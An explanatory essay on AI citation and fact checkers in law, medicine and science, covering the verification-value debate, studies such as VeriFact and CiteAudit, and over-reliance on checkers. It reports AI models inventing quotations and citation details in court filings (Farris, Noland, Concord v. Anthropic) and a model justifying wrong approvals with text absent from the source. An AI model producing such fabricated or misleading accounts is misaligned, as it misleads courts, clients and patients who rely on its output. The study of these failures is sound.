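Even an accurate checker leaves the lawyer with reading to do. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that this work often uses up whatever time AI saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, claims that gains in efficiency bring "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. The argument has six steps:

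1. A language model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no built-in connection to the facts, so anything it writes may be false.
2. Users can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't tell which parts to trust.
3. Lawyers owe courts and clients honesty and accuracy, so they must verify everything the model produces.
4. The net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification.
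5. The more important the output, the more it matters to verify it, so the cost rises with the gain.
6. Automated checks may have the same two flaws as the model, so they don't remove the cost.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value will often be negligible for research, drafting and document review. In a shorter 2025 article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he calls this a hypothesis and acknowledges that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

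The first two steps are broadly right, although the error rates Yuvaraj cites for legal tools come from the 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw products. The subtraction is also hard to dispute, but it leaves out the work created for other people. Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a brief doesn't verify it, the opposing lawyer, the law clerks and the judge are left to do so.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that checking takes longer when AI saves more drafting time. Checking 40 citations takes the same time whether the draft took ten hours or ten minutes to write, so a faster draft should increase the net saving. Checking does take longer if AI drafts contain more citations or more obscure ones, as the newer ChatGPT models' drafts did. But that depends on the draft, and a lawyer can ask for fewer citations.

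Lawyers who make the argument usually illustrate it with hypothetical hours. In *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, published in Above the Law, Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski imagine that AI does ten hours of research almost instantly but leaves 25 citations that take at least eight hours to check. That is at least 19 minutes per citation, so AI saves at most two hours. In a later Above the Law article, they suppose that AI cuts research from six hours to 30 minutes but that checking and correcting the result takes ten hours, a net loss of four and a half hours.

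The second example needs an explanation, because a lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the cases. Checking an AI draft should take longer than doing all the research by hand only if the draft cites more cases, cites some that don't exist, or cites cases the lawyer would otherwise have used without reading.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that verification was always part of a lawyer's job and that AI has only exposed how often lawyers skipped it. It describes litigators who rely on headnotes and reuse citations from old filings. A commenter who had practiced for over 30 years replied that he had never seen such habits, and that invented cases do create new work, since a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

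Both are partly right. Lawyers already had to read the real cases they cited, and AI moves that reading from before the draft to after it. The only new work is searching for cases that turn out to be fake. A database lookup eliminates much of that work, at least for cases in printed reporters.

The balance also depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) published a version of the argument in which verification takes little work for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. This version is easier to defend than a general rule, and it allows for large savings on work that never reaches a court.

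### What a checker does to the reading

Embry and Rogozinski think software can solve the problem. They write that Clearbrief's Cite Check Report "eliminates the paradox" because it checks citations quickly and without generative AI. They offer no measurements, and much of their account comes from the company. A high similarity score also doesn't show that a case supports the point it is cited for.

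A more modest reply to Yuvaraj is that a checker shows lawyers where to read first. Verma takes this position, arguing that tools can reduce review time if they clearly separate the easy checks from the hard ones. We can estimate how many hours this might save on the 40-citation brief by assuming that each citation takes 19 minutes, as in the Above the Law example, and that the lawyer recognizes every error on reading the source.

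| What the lawyer reads | Time | Errors found, on average | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 citations, without a checker | 12.8 hours | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| The 7.1 that GPT-5.4 flags | 2.3 hours | 1.64 | 1.4 |
| The 32.9 that GPT-5.4 clears | 10.5 hours | 0.36 | 29 |

The flagged citations are the place to start. Whether to read the rest depends on how serious a missed error could be. Ten hours is a lot of time for a one-in-three chance of finding a wrong page number, but it may be reasonable if the missed error could be a false statement of what a court held.

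If a lawyer must read every source, as Yuvaraj believes, the checker saves no reading time, though it may still catch errors the lawyer misses. It saves time only if the lawyer may skip checking some of what it clears, and Williams points out that without measured error rates a lawyer has no basis for verifying less. Skipping is easier to justify when a lookup has confirmed that a case exists than when a model has judged that the case supports a claim.

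Embry and Rogozinski describe a local lawyer who receives a 60-page brief with 150 citations at 3 p.m. and has to file it by 5 p.m. That allows 48 seconds per citation, which is too little time to read everything. If these were all pinpoint citations and 5% were wrong, GPT-5.4 would flag about 27, leaving the lawyer four and a half minutes to check each one. It would also miss one or two of the seven or eight errors. The lawyer would do far better with the checker than without it, but would probably still file a brief containing an error.

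All the estimates of hours in this debate are assumptions. Slaw objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, but gives no timings for its own claim that editing an AI draft is faster than writing one. Verma did not measure the time or cost of a full audit. Liu and colleagues counted the software's steps but did not time anyone reviewing the flags. CiteCheck AI took 50 seconds on the *Mata* brief, but that is machine time and covers only checking whether the cases exist. To test Yuvaraj's hypothesis, researchers would have to time lawyers auditing the same briefs with and without a checker, and count the errors left.

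## How the checks change in medicine and science

Checkers for medical and scientific writing use much the same methods as legal checkers. They look up sources, match quotations and have a model judge whether a passage supports a claim. How well this works depends on what the source is, who holds it and what counts as support.

| Text to check | Source | Who holds it | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|---|
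| Legal brief | Court opinions, statutes and the case record | Courts and commercial services, with gaps in the free collections | The source establishes the proposition as the brief words it |
| Note about a patient | The patient's health record | The hospital or clinic, in private | Earlier entries contain the fact or clearly imply it |
| Answer to a medical question | Guidelines, research papers and health websites | Medical societies and publishers, often online | The source backs every detail of the claim |
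| Scientific reference list | Published papers | Publishers hold the papers, and free databases index them | The paper exists, and its title, authors and other details match |

Clinical notes differ most from legal briefs because they usually have no citations. A checker can open the case that a brief cites, but a note may state only that the patient has lung disease, so the checker has to search the patient's record for the evidence.

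### Checking a note against the patient's record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Stanford Medicine, built a system for this task and describe it in *VeriFact*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the note into single claims, such as "The patient has a history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease).
2. The same model splits all the other notes in the patient's record, and the system stores the results as facts.
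3. For each claim, the system searches the stored facts for similar meanings and matching words. A second model then ranks the results by relevance, and the best versions of the system keep the top 50.
4. Llama compares the claim with those facts, which carry the date and type of the note they came from. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

In one example, the system checked an AI-written summary of a 77-year-old man's treatment for an infected bile duct and marked 27 of the 30 claims as supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed they had done it for a procedure. It also rejected the claim that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and found nothing in the record about vomiting.

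The summary gave septic shock, in a single sentence, as the reason for both the man's intubation and the drugs that raised his blood pressure. Splitting that sentence let the model reject one claim without rejecting the other. But splitting can also create errors. From a sentence that listed several tests and findings, Llama extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

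### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymized intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, the clinician's original and one that Llama wrote from the notes. The researchers split each summary once into sentences and once into single claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. Other physicians settled the 478 statements without a clear answer.

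The labeling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need nearly two hours to check the roughly 45 individual claims in an average summary. Few hospitals could spare that much time for every discharge.

On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact at its best settings matched the final labels for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues think this suggests the system is better than the average clinician at checking facts against a record.

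The comparison favors the software, because VeriFact's labels were checked against a consensus, while each clinician's were checked against those of another clinician who could also be wrong. If clinicians make mistakes independently and at the same rate, two who agree 88.5% of the time would each match the correct label about 94% of the time. The figure for sentences would be about 92%. By this estimate, VeriFact was somewhat worse than one clinician on single claims and about as good on sentences. That is a strong result for a model from 2024, and a newer one would probably do better.

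Agreement is also a weak measure of how many errors a checker catches. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a program that approved everything would also score high. Clinicians often disagreed about errors. When at least one of the three chose "not supported" for a statement, they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Selecting those statements exaggerates the disagreement because it leaves out the ones nobody questioned, but the low agreement still suggests that the labels are least certain for possible errors, the statements for which a checker matters most.

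VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians. Even with the two negative labels merged, it matched the final labels for only 79.2% of single claims. The clinicians had talked to the patients and read notes from other parts of the hospital, and none of this was in the record VeriFact searched. Chung and colleagues warn that its agreement on AI drafts could fall toward the same level once a clinician edits them.

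A doctor who improves a draft by adding what the patient just said would therefore get more flags. "Not addressed" can mean the model invented something or the doctor recorded something new, and recording new information is the main purpose of most notes. A checker would need other evidence, such as a recording of the visit, to tell the two cases apart.

VeriFact also can't detect when a note leaves out an important fact, and tools that examine only the citations in a brief have the same limit.

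### Whether sources support medical answers

People also ask chatbots general medical questions, and the answers often cite sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests those citations with a program called SourceCheckup. The program generates common medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and has a language model check every statement against the sources.

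The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements were spread randomly, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported. They were probably concentrated in certain answers, so the average rate is a poor guide to any single answer.

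Doctors checked a sample of the program's verdicts. Describing an earlier round, Stanford HAI's *generating medical errors* reports that the program agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is the same uneven comparison as in the VeriFact study.

More recent models attach evidence reliably, but often too little of it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow each claim with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quoted words were in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses, and then a language model judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim. The same order of checks would help with pinpoint citations in law.

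| Model | Claims with a confirmed quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | The same after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 looks poor in the third column, but nearly all its quotations supported at least part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for about three-quarters of the claims that had lacked it. Most flags on this model's answers would therefore mean that the quotation was too short, not that the claim was wrong. A reader can't tell which from the quotation alone, so a checker should look for better evidence before reporting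 a claim as unsupported.

Ratings by doctors also suggest that outright mismatches have become uncommon, at least on one topic. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026, and requested references after each answer. The share of sources that fully supported their claims rose from 80.1% to 86.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2026, six sources (2.6%) gave no support and about 11% gave partial support.

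The two urologists who rated the answers knew which version of ChatGPT had written each one, which may have influenced their ratings. Their results are also hard to compare with those of Wu and colleagues, who counted statements instead of sources and covered far more of medicine.

By 2026, 96.9% of the sources in the testicular cancer study came from reputable publishers, well above the share that fully supported their claims. Even a supported claim can be a poor basis for treatment, so *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) includes a check on whether a source is adequate for the user's situation, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. Adequacy depends on the study's design, date and patients. One small trial in young men rarely settles how to treat an elderly woman, even if the answer describes the trial accurately, whereas a single binding court decision can establish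 a rule of law.

### Looking up scientific references

For scientific papers, most checkers test whether the references exist and have the right details, not whether they support the text. The checker extracts the paper's reference list, splits each entry into title, authors, journal, year and identifier, and searches databases for a match. The main databases are free and include Crossref, which holds the records that publishers register, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which index papers from many sources.

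A legal lookup starts with the reporter citation, but a scientific one can start with the paper's title, which is usually long and distinctive. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the title is also the part models get right most often when they cite real papers, while the DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper's web page, is the least accurate. *Med-V1* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the fewest supported medical claims when they had to cite papers by DOI or PubMed number alone.

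Some of these errors are avoidable. Two researchers had the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite in a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and they asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the published commentary could not be found in public databases, and the journal retracted it in July 2026, according to *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on such retractions. Looking up each PubMed number would have returned the correct details.

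Invented references are still rare in most of the literature. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes two large studies. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The other study measured how often cited titles appeared in no database, then subtracted the rate from before language models. It estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, were hallucinated in 2025. The estimate was 1.91% for SSRN, a site for social science and law papers that have often not been peer reviewed.

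### Five reference checkers compared

Badalova and Mayr also tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors and DOIs as well as references they couldn't verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Recall | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
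| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it would wrongly flag about 25 of every 50 sound references. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in this test. It is designed for PDFs in the format of one group of conferences, or for separate bibliography files, which may explain the result. For the other four tools, a flag roughly doubled the odds that a reference had a problem.

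The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with different papers. The false positive rates are harder to dismiss, because every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' limits partly to errors in reading PDFs, sensitivity to formatting and missing database records.

The tools also differ in how much they search. CheckIfExist (Abbonato, 2026) is a website that queries Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. HalluCiteChecker uses local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science and related fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report that it runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. This helps reviewers who aren't allowed to send an unpublished paper to an outside service, but most of a medical paper's references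 would be missing from those databases.

### What CiteAudit found in real manuscripts

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *CiteAudit*. They made 2,500 faulty references by altering real ones, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding an author or changing the journal. They mixed these with 3,586 correct references. They also collected 3,356 references from real manuscripts and public archives, of which 467 were faulty. They count any serious mismatch as "fake", so the label covers real papers with a wrong author as well as papers that don't exist.

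The researchers built their own checker, also called CiteAudit. It extracts the details of each reference and compares them with references it has already verified. If none is close enough, it searches the web and then, if necessary, Google Scholar and publishers' pages. A language model makes the final comparison.

| System | Faulty references caught, altered set | Correct references flagged, altered set | Faulty references caught, real set | Correct references flagged, real set |
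|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that their altered references are a good substitute for real errors, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of both. But that comparison covers only faulty references. GPTZero's false positive rate on correct references was nearly three times as high in the real set, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging none of them to flagging almost half. Real reference lists contain abbreviations, missing fields and preprints that later appeared in journals, so a test on clean references can make a checker look far more precise than it will be in use.

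CiteAudit's own results barely changed between the two sets, which is impressive, but its designers also labeled the data. One of its shortcuts looks risky. The system approves a reference without searching for it if its embedding is at least 0.92 similar to that of a reference it has already verified. A reference with one wrong author could therefore pass if the correct version had already been verified.

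Even a 5% false positive rate is high for screening a whole literature. If 0.27% of references were invented, CiteAudit would raise about 20 false alarms for each invented reference it found. Some of its other flags would be useful because they would point to real papers cited with wrong details. These references should be corrected rather than rejected, so a report should distinguish them from invented ones. The benchmark in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) does this by using three verdicts instead of two and identifying which field is wrong.

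### What journals and conferences do with a flag

AI research conferences have been the strictest. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen*. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading conference on language technology, went further and rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted. ACL says an automated system flagged references in the final versions, and senior organizers then confirmed by hand that the cited papers did not exist. It later allowed the authors to resubmit through the normal process.

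*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that about 300 papers at ACL's conferences cite nonexistent work, and that half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025. EMNLP now has GPTZero's detector check every reference in every submission. According to GPTZero's announcement, organizers will verify the flags and may reject a paper with any unverifiable reference. They may also bar all its authors from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027.

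Penalties this heavy make the human check essential. At the false positive rate that Shi and colleagues measured, GPTZero would wrongly flag about 23 of 50 correct references. The company may have improved its detector since then, but the organizers should still expect most flags on an honestly written paper to be wrong.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has been less decisive. An analysis found that at least 53 accepted papers from 2025 contained a hallucinated reference. The board responded that it was "actively monitoring developments", according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), which interprets that response as uncertainty about what to do.

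The medical journal *The Lancet* uses automated screening to flag references that existing databases can't verify, and editors investigate the suspicious ones, Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, told 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. The journal rejects any paper with inappropriate hallucinated references, even one it had initially accepted. Kleinert acknowledged that current tools can't always recognize a realistic fake. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they also use automated checks and had found no fake references in their published papers.

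Correcting a published paper can take much longer. In November 2025, a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published an article that cited a nonexistent *Nature* paper attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The journal had not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

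### Missing entries, wrong records and absent opponents

A failed lookup is easier to resolve in science than in American law. Many real works are missing from the databases, but an editor can ask the author for a DOI or a copy, and anyone can follow a DOI without a subscription to a research service. In medicine, a gap in the patient's records may not be evidence that a claim in a clinical note is wrong. If a patient is new to a hospital and the old records haven't arrived, VeriFact will label much of an accurate note "not addressed".

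Even when a tool finds a source, the source may be wrong. Patient records, like testimony, are only evidence, and they contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from one note to the next. VeriFact treats all of it as true. After a doctor corrects a mistake in a new note, the old entry stays in the record, where the system can still find it. Each stored fact has a date, but changing how the system presented the dates made little difference to its accuracy, so it may not give a later correction as much weight as a doctor would.

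In science, the closest equivalent of an overruled case is a paper that a journal has retracted. Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions that a checker could search. Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the five tools lists no such check among the tools' features, so a retracted paper with correct citation details could pass as verified.

Law also has a safeguard that medicine lacks, because the opposing lawyer has a strong interest in finding false citations and the judge has a reason to look for them too. Peer reviewers play a similar but weaker role in science. ACL's reviewers found many nonexistent references but missed others in more than 100 papers. The next doctor to read a clinical note is using it to treat the patient and usually has no reason to compare each sentence with the record.

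The author's own check is therefore often the only one, and it can be informal. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked AI output by rereading it, asking the model more questions, and relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling. Some also looked at the sources the AI gave.

A mistake that a doctor misses becomes part of the patient's record. If an AI-written summary contains an invented diagnosis and the doctor signs it, VeriFact would store that diagnosis as a fact. If the next note repeats it, VeriFact could mark that note as supported.

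## How professionals come to trust a checker too much

A checker can make a document less reliable if it leads people to stop reading the sources. Experiments with doctors show how this might happen. Many doctors gave up a correct answer after an AI system offered a wrong one with sources that seemed to support it. Much less is known about lawyers, because most court incidents involve no checker and the closest legal experiment tested law students, who caught most of the software's mistakes.

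### What counts as over-reliance

A user over-relies on a tool when they accept output that they would have found to be wrong by checking it themselves. Suppose a lawyer files a citation that a checker marked as supported, but the opinion never discusses the point. The lawyer over-relied on the checker if they would have noticed the error by reading the opinion, but not if the opinion is so unclear that they would have misread it too.

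Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it led people to miss problems that a system failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. A lawyer using a citation checker could likewise miss a bad citation that the tool cleared, or delete a good one that it flagged.

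Other kinds of behavior can look like over-reliance but call for different remedies.

| Behavior | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never checking | A lawyer files an AI draft without opening any of the cases | A check of any kind |
| Trusting a brand | A lawyer skips the check because the draft came from a well-known research service | Error rates for that product, and the same check as for any other draft |
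| Over-relying on a checker | A lawyer sees a green mark and doesn't read a case that plainly contradicts the brief | A report that shows what the tool checked |
| Reasonable trust | A lawyer uses a lookup to confirm that cases exist, then reads them for support | Keeping up with the tool's limits as it changes |

A lawyer who reasonably relies on a lookup will still occasionally miss a mistake that a personal search would have found. By the definition above, relying on the lookup in that instance is over-reliance, but the general practice may still be sensible if the lawyer knows how often the lookup fails and how much a missed error would matter.

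### Court incidents with little or no checking

In most court incidents, someone filed text written by a model and nobody opened the cases it cited. These incidents are good evidence that people need to check citations, but they are not evidence of how people use checkers. Rulings are also a skewed sample, because judges never hear about the invented cases that a checker caught before filing.

Trust in a brand may have played a part in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a drug defendant's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant, to produce a first draft of the main brief. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours, and repeated the process for the reply brief. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel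 Skill Results".

The briefs contained three invented quotations, though every case they cited was real. They attributed one quotation to the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to decisions whose holdings they also misstated. According to the main brief, the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentencing increase, when it had upheld the increase. The brief also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

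A database lookup would have found both cases and flagged nothing, but a word search of the two opinions would have shown that neither quotation was in them. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft, and there is no indication in the opinion that he ran a citation checker. He also told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, so it is unclear how much he trusted the brand. The judges still warned lawyers to learn a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

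### Chatbots as checkers in *Noland*

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) is a closer example of over-reliance on a checker. The lawyer wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT improve them, and then had other chatbots look for errors. At oral argument, he admitted that he never read the improved versions before filing them. He also said he had not known that AI often invents sources, so he had not checked the quotations by hand.

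Reading the cases would have been enough to catch the errors. His brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. *Schimmel v. Levin*, which he cited on repeated motions for summary judgment, never mentions summary judgment.

The opinion does not record what the other chatbots reported. The lawyer relied on them too much if they approved the quotations, or too little if he ignored doubts they raised.

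In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, concludes from the case that AI cannot verify AI. That conclusion is too broad, because in the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations when it could open the opinions.

### A manual check that missed the title

People also miss errors when they check without software. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers, Anthropic's lawyers filed a statement by a witness, Ms. Chen, about how many records the parties should sample. One footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician* with the wrong title and authors.

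Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that a lawyer at her firm, Latham & Watkins, had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but an inaccurate title and the wrong authors.

The firm then checked the citation by hand. The reviewers clicked the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported the statement and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they missed the wrong title and authors. They also missed another wrong title and a wrong company name that Claude had introduced elsewhere in the footnotes. Chen had also reviewed the article before filing.

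The two sides disagreed about what to call the error. Dukanovic described it as an honest citation mistake, since the article existed and supported the testimony. The publishers replied in *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that the statement contained hallucinations generated by Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that when the issue first came up in court, the magistrate judge had called it very serious and distinguished a missed citation from an AI hallucination. Both sides were partly right, because the source was real but Claude had invented details in the citation.

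This case shows that a person's own check can fail even with the source open. It was not over-reliance on a checker, because the firm did not describe using one. The reviewers concentrated on whether the article supported the testimony, which is a harder question and one that software handles less well. A program that compared the footnote with the record behind the link would have caught the wrong title and authors immediately.

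### How people come to skip the source

A checker's labels can encourage over-reliance if they are misleading. If a report puts a green mark beside a citation because the case exists, a hurried reader may take the mark as approval of the whole sentence. In *Farris*, both *Washington* and *Anthony* would have received that mark from a tool that checked only whether cases exist. Filevine warns that its system may label a citation "verified" without checking the parenthetical.

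Professionals can also come to trust a check the tool does badly because it does another check well. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave correct ratings 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Similarly, a lawyer may come to trust a checker that correctly identifies hundreds of real cases, and then accept its wrong judgment about whether one of them supports the brief.

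Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing. Verma found that GPT-5 often justified its approval of a wrong page with text that was not on the page, so a lawyer who reads only the explanation sees what looks like proof. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that tested explanations of skin diagnoses on nearly 800 people and was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors' accuracy stayed about the same, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did.

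The effort of checking also affects how much people defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labeling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. This is a problem for citation checking because the verdicts that software gets wrong most often, such as those on whether a long opinion supports a claim, also take people the longest to check.

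False alarms could make people stop paying attention to a checker's flags. In the earlier example of a 40-citation brief, only 23% of GPT-5.4's flags would be right, and the first five flags a lawyer opened would all be false about one time in four. The lawyer might then skim the rest and miss a correct one. That would be trusting the tool too little, but the lawyer would still file the bad citation. The experiments in this section did not test this effect.

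Several reviewers may each assume that someone else has read the case. This could plausibly happen on a team where an assistant runs the checker, a junior lawyer clears the flags and a partner signs. As an invented example, suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 4%. But if each relied on the other and caught only half, together they would miss 25%, more than the 20% missed by the single reviewer.

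The opposing side does not reliably catch errors the team missed. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed invented quotations and misstated holdings in a government lawyer's filing, and the court confirmed them. But in *Noland*, the other side did not alert the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only when the judges asked the lawyer to explain them.

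### Experiments with law students and judges

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest legal experiment, a randomized study. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment. California law requires the company to prove certain facts first, such as the date of the last payment and who has owned the debt. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

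The researchers built an assistant that retrieves the relevant pages, copies quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the filings. It then recommends whether to mark each requirement as satisfied and shows the evidence beside the recommendation. The task is much like checking a brief's factual claims against the record.

In the study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training before the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

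Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Based on the published recall figures, they also caught 75 of the 89 defects, while the others caught 67.

Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing how students with and without the assistant handled cases where its recommendation was wrong. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students got right. When checking whether the evidence supported the debtor's address, the aided group caught 12 defects and the unaided group caught 13. That difference could easily be chance, but a similar pattern across several requirements suggests slight over-reliance. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from over-reliance.

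The result is encouraging, although the students were new to the task and had more than twice as long per case as court staff. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have reduced the number of defects credited to the unaided group, who worked more slowly. A tired attorney who has used the tool for a year might trust it more than someone using it for the first time.

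Evidence on judges comes from a different kind of tool, risk-assessment programs, which estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI and judging, finds that these programs have at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. One study it describes found that the programs' influence decreased over time.

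Judges' resistance to risk scores weakens any claim that legal professionals automatically defer to software. But it is weak evidence that lawyers will keep opening the cases a citation checker has cleared. A judge can dismiss a risk score without looking anything up, and following the score does not save hours of reading, whereas relying on a citation checker does.

### Experiments with doctors

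In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how sources affect a doctor's trust. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports to answer questions about skin disease with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

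Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the doctor or only CORA was initially right.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong, CORA right | Doctor right, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 adopted the right answer | 15 of 23 gave up the right answer |
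| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 adopted the right answer | 2 of 25 gave up the right answer |

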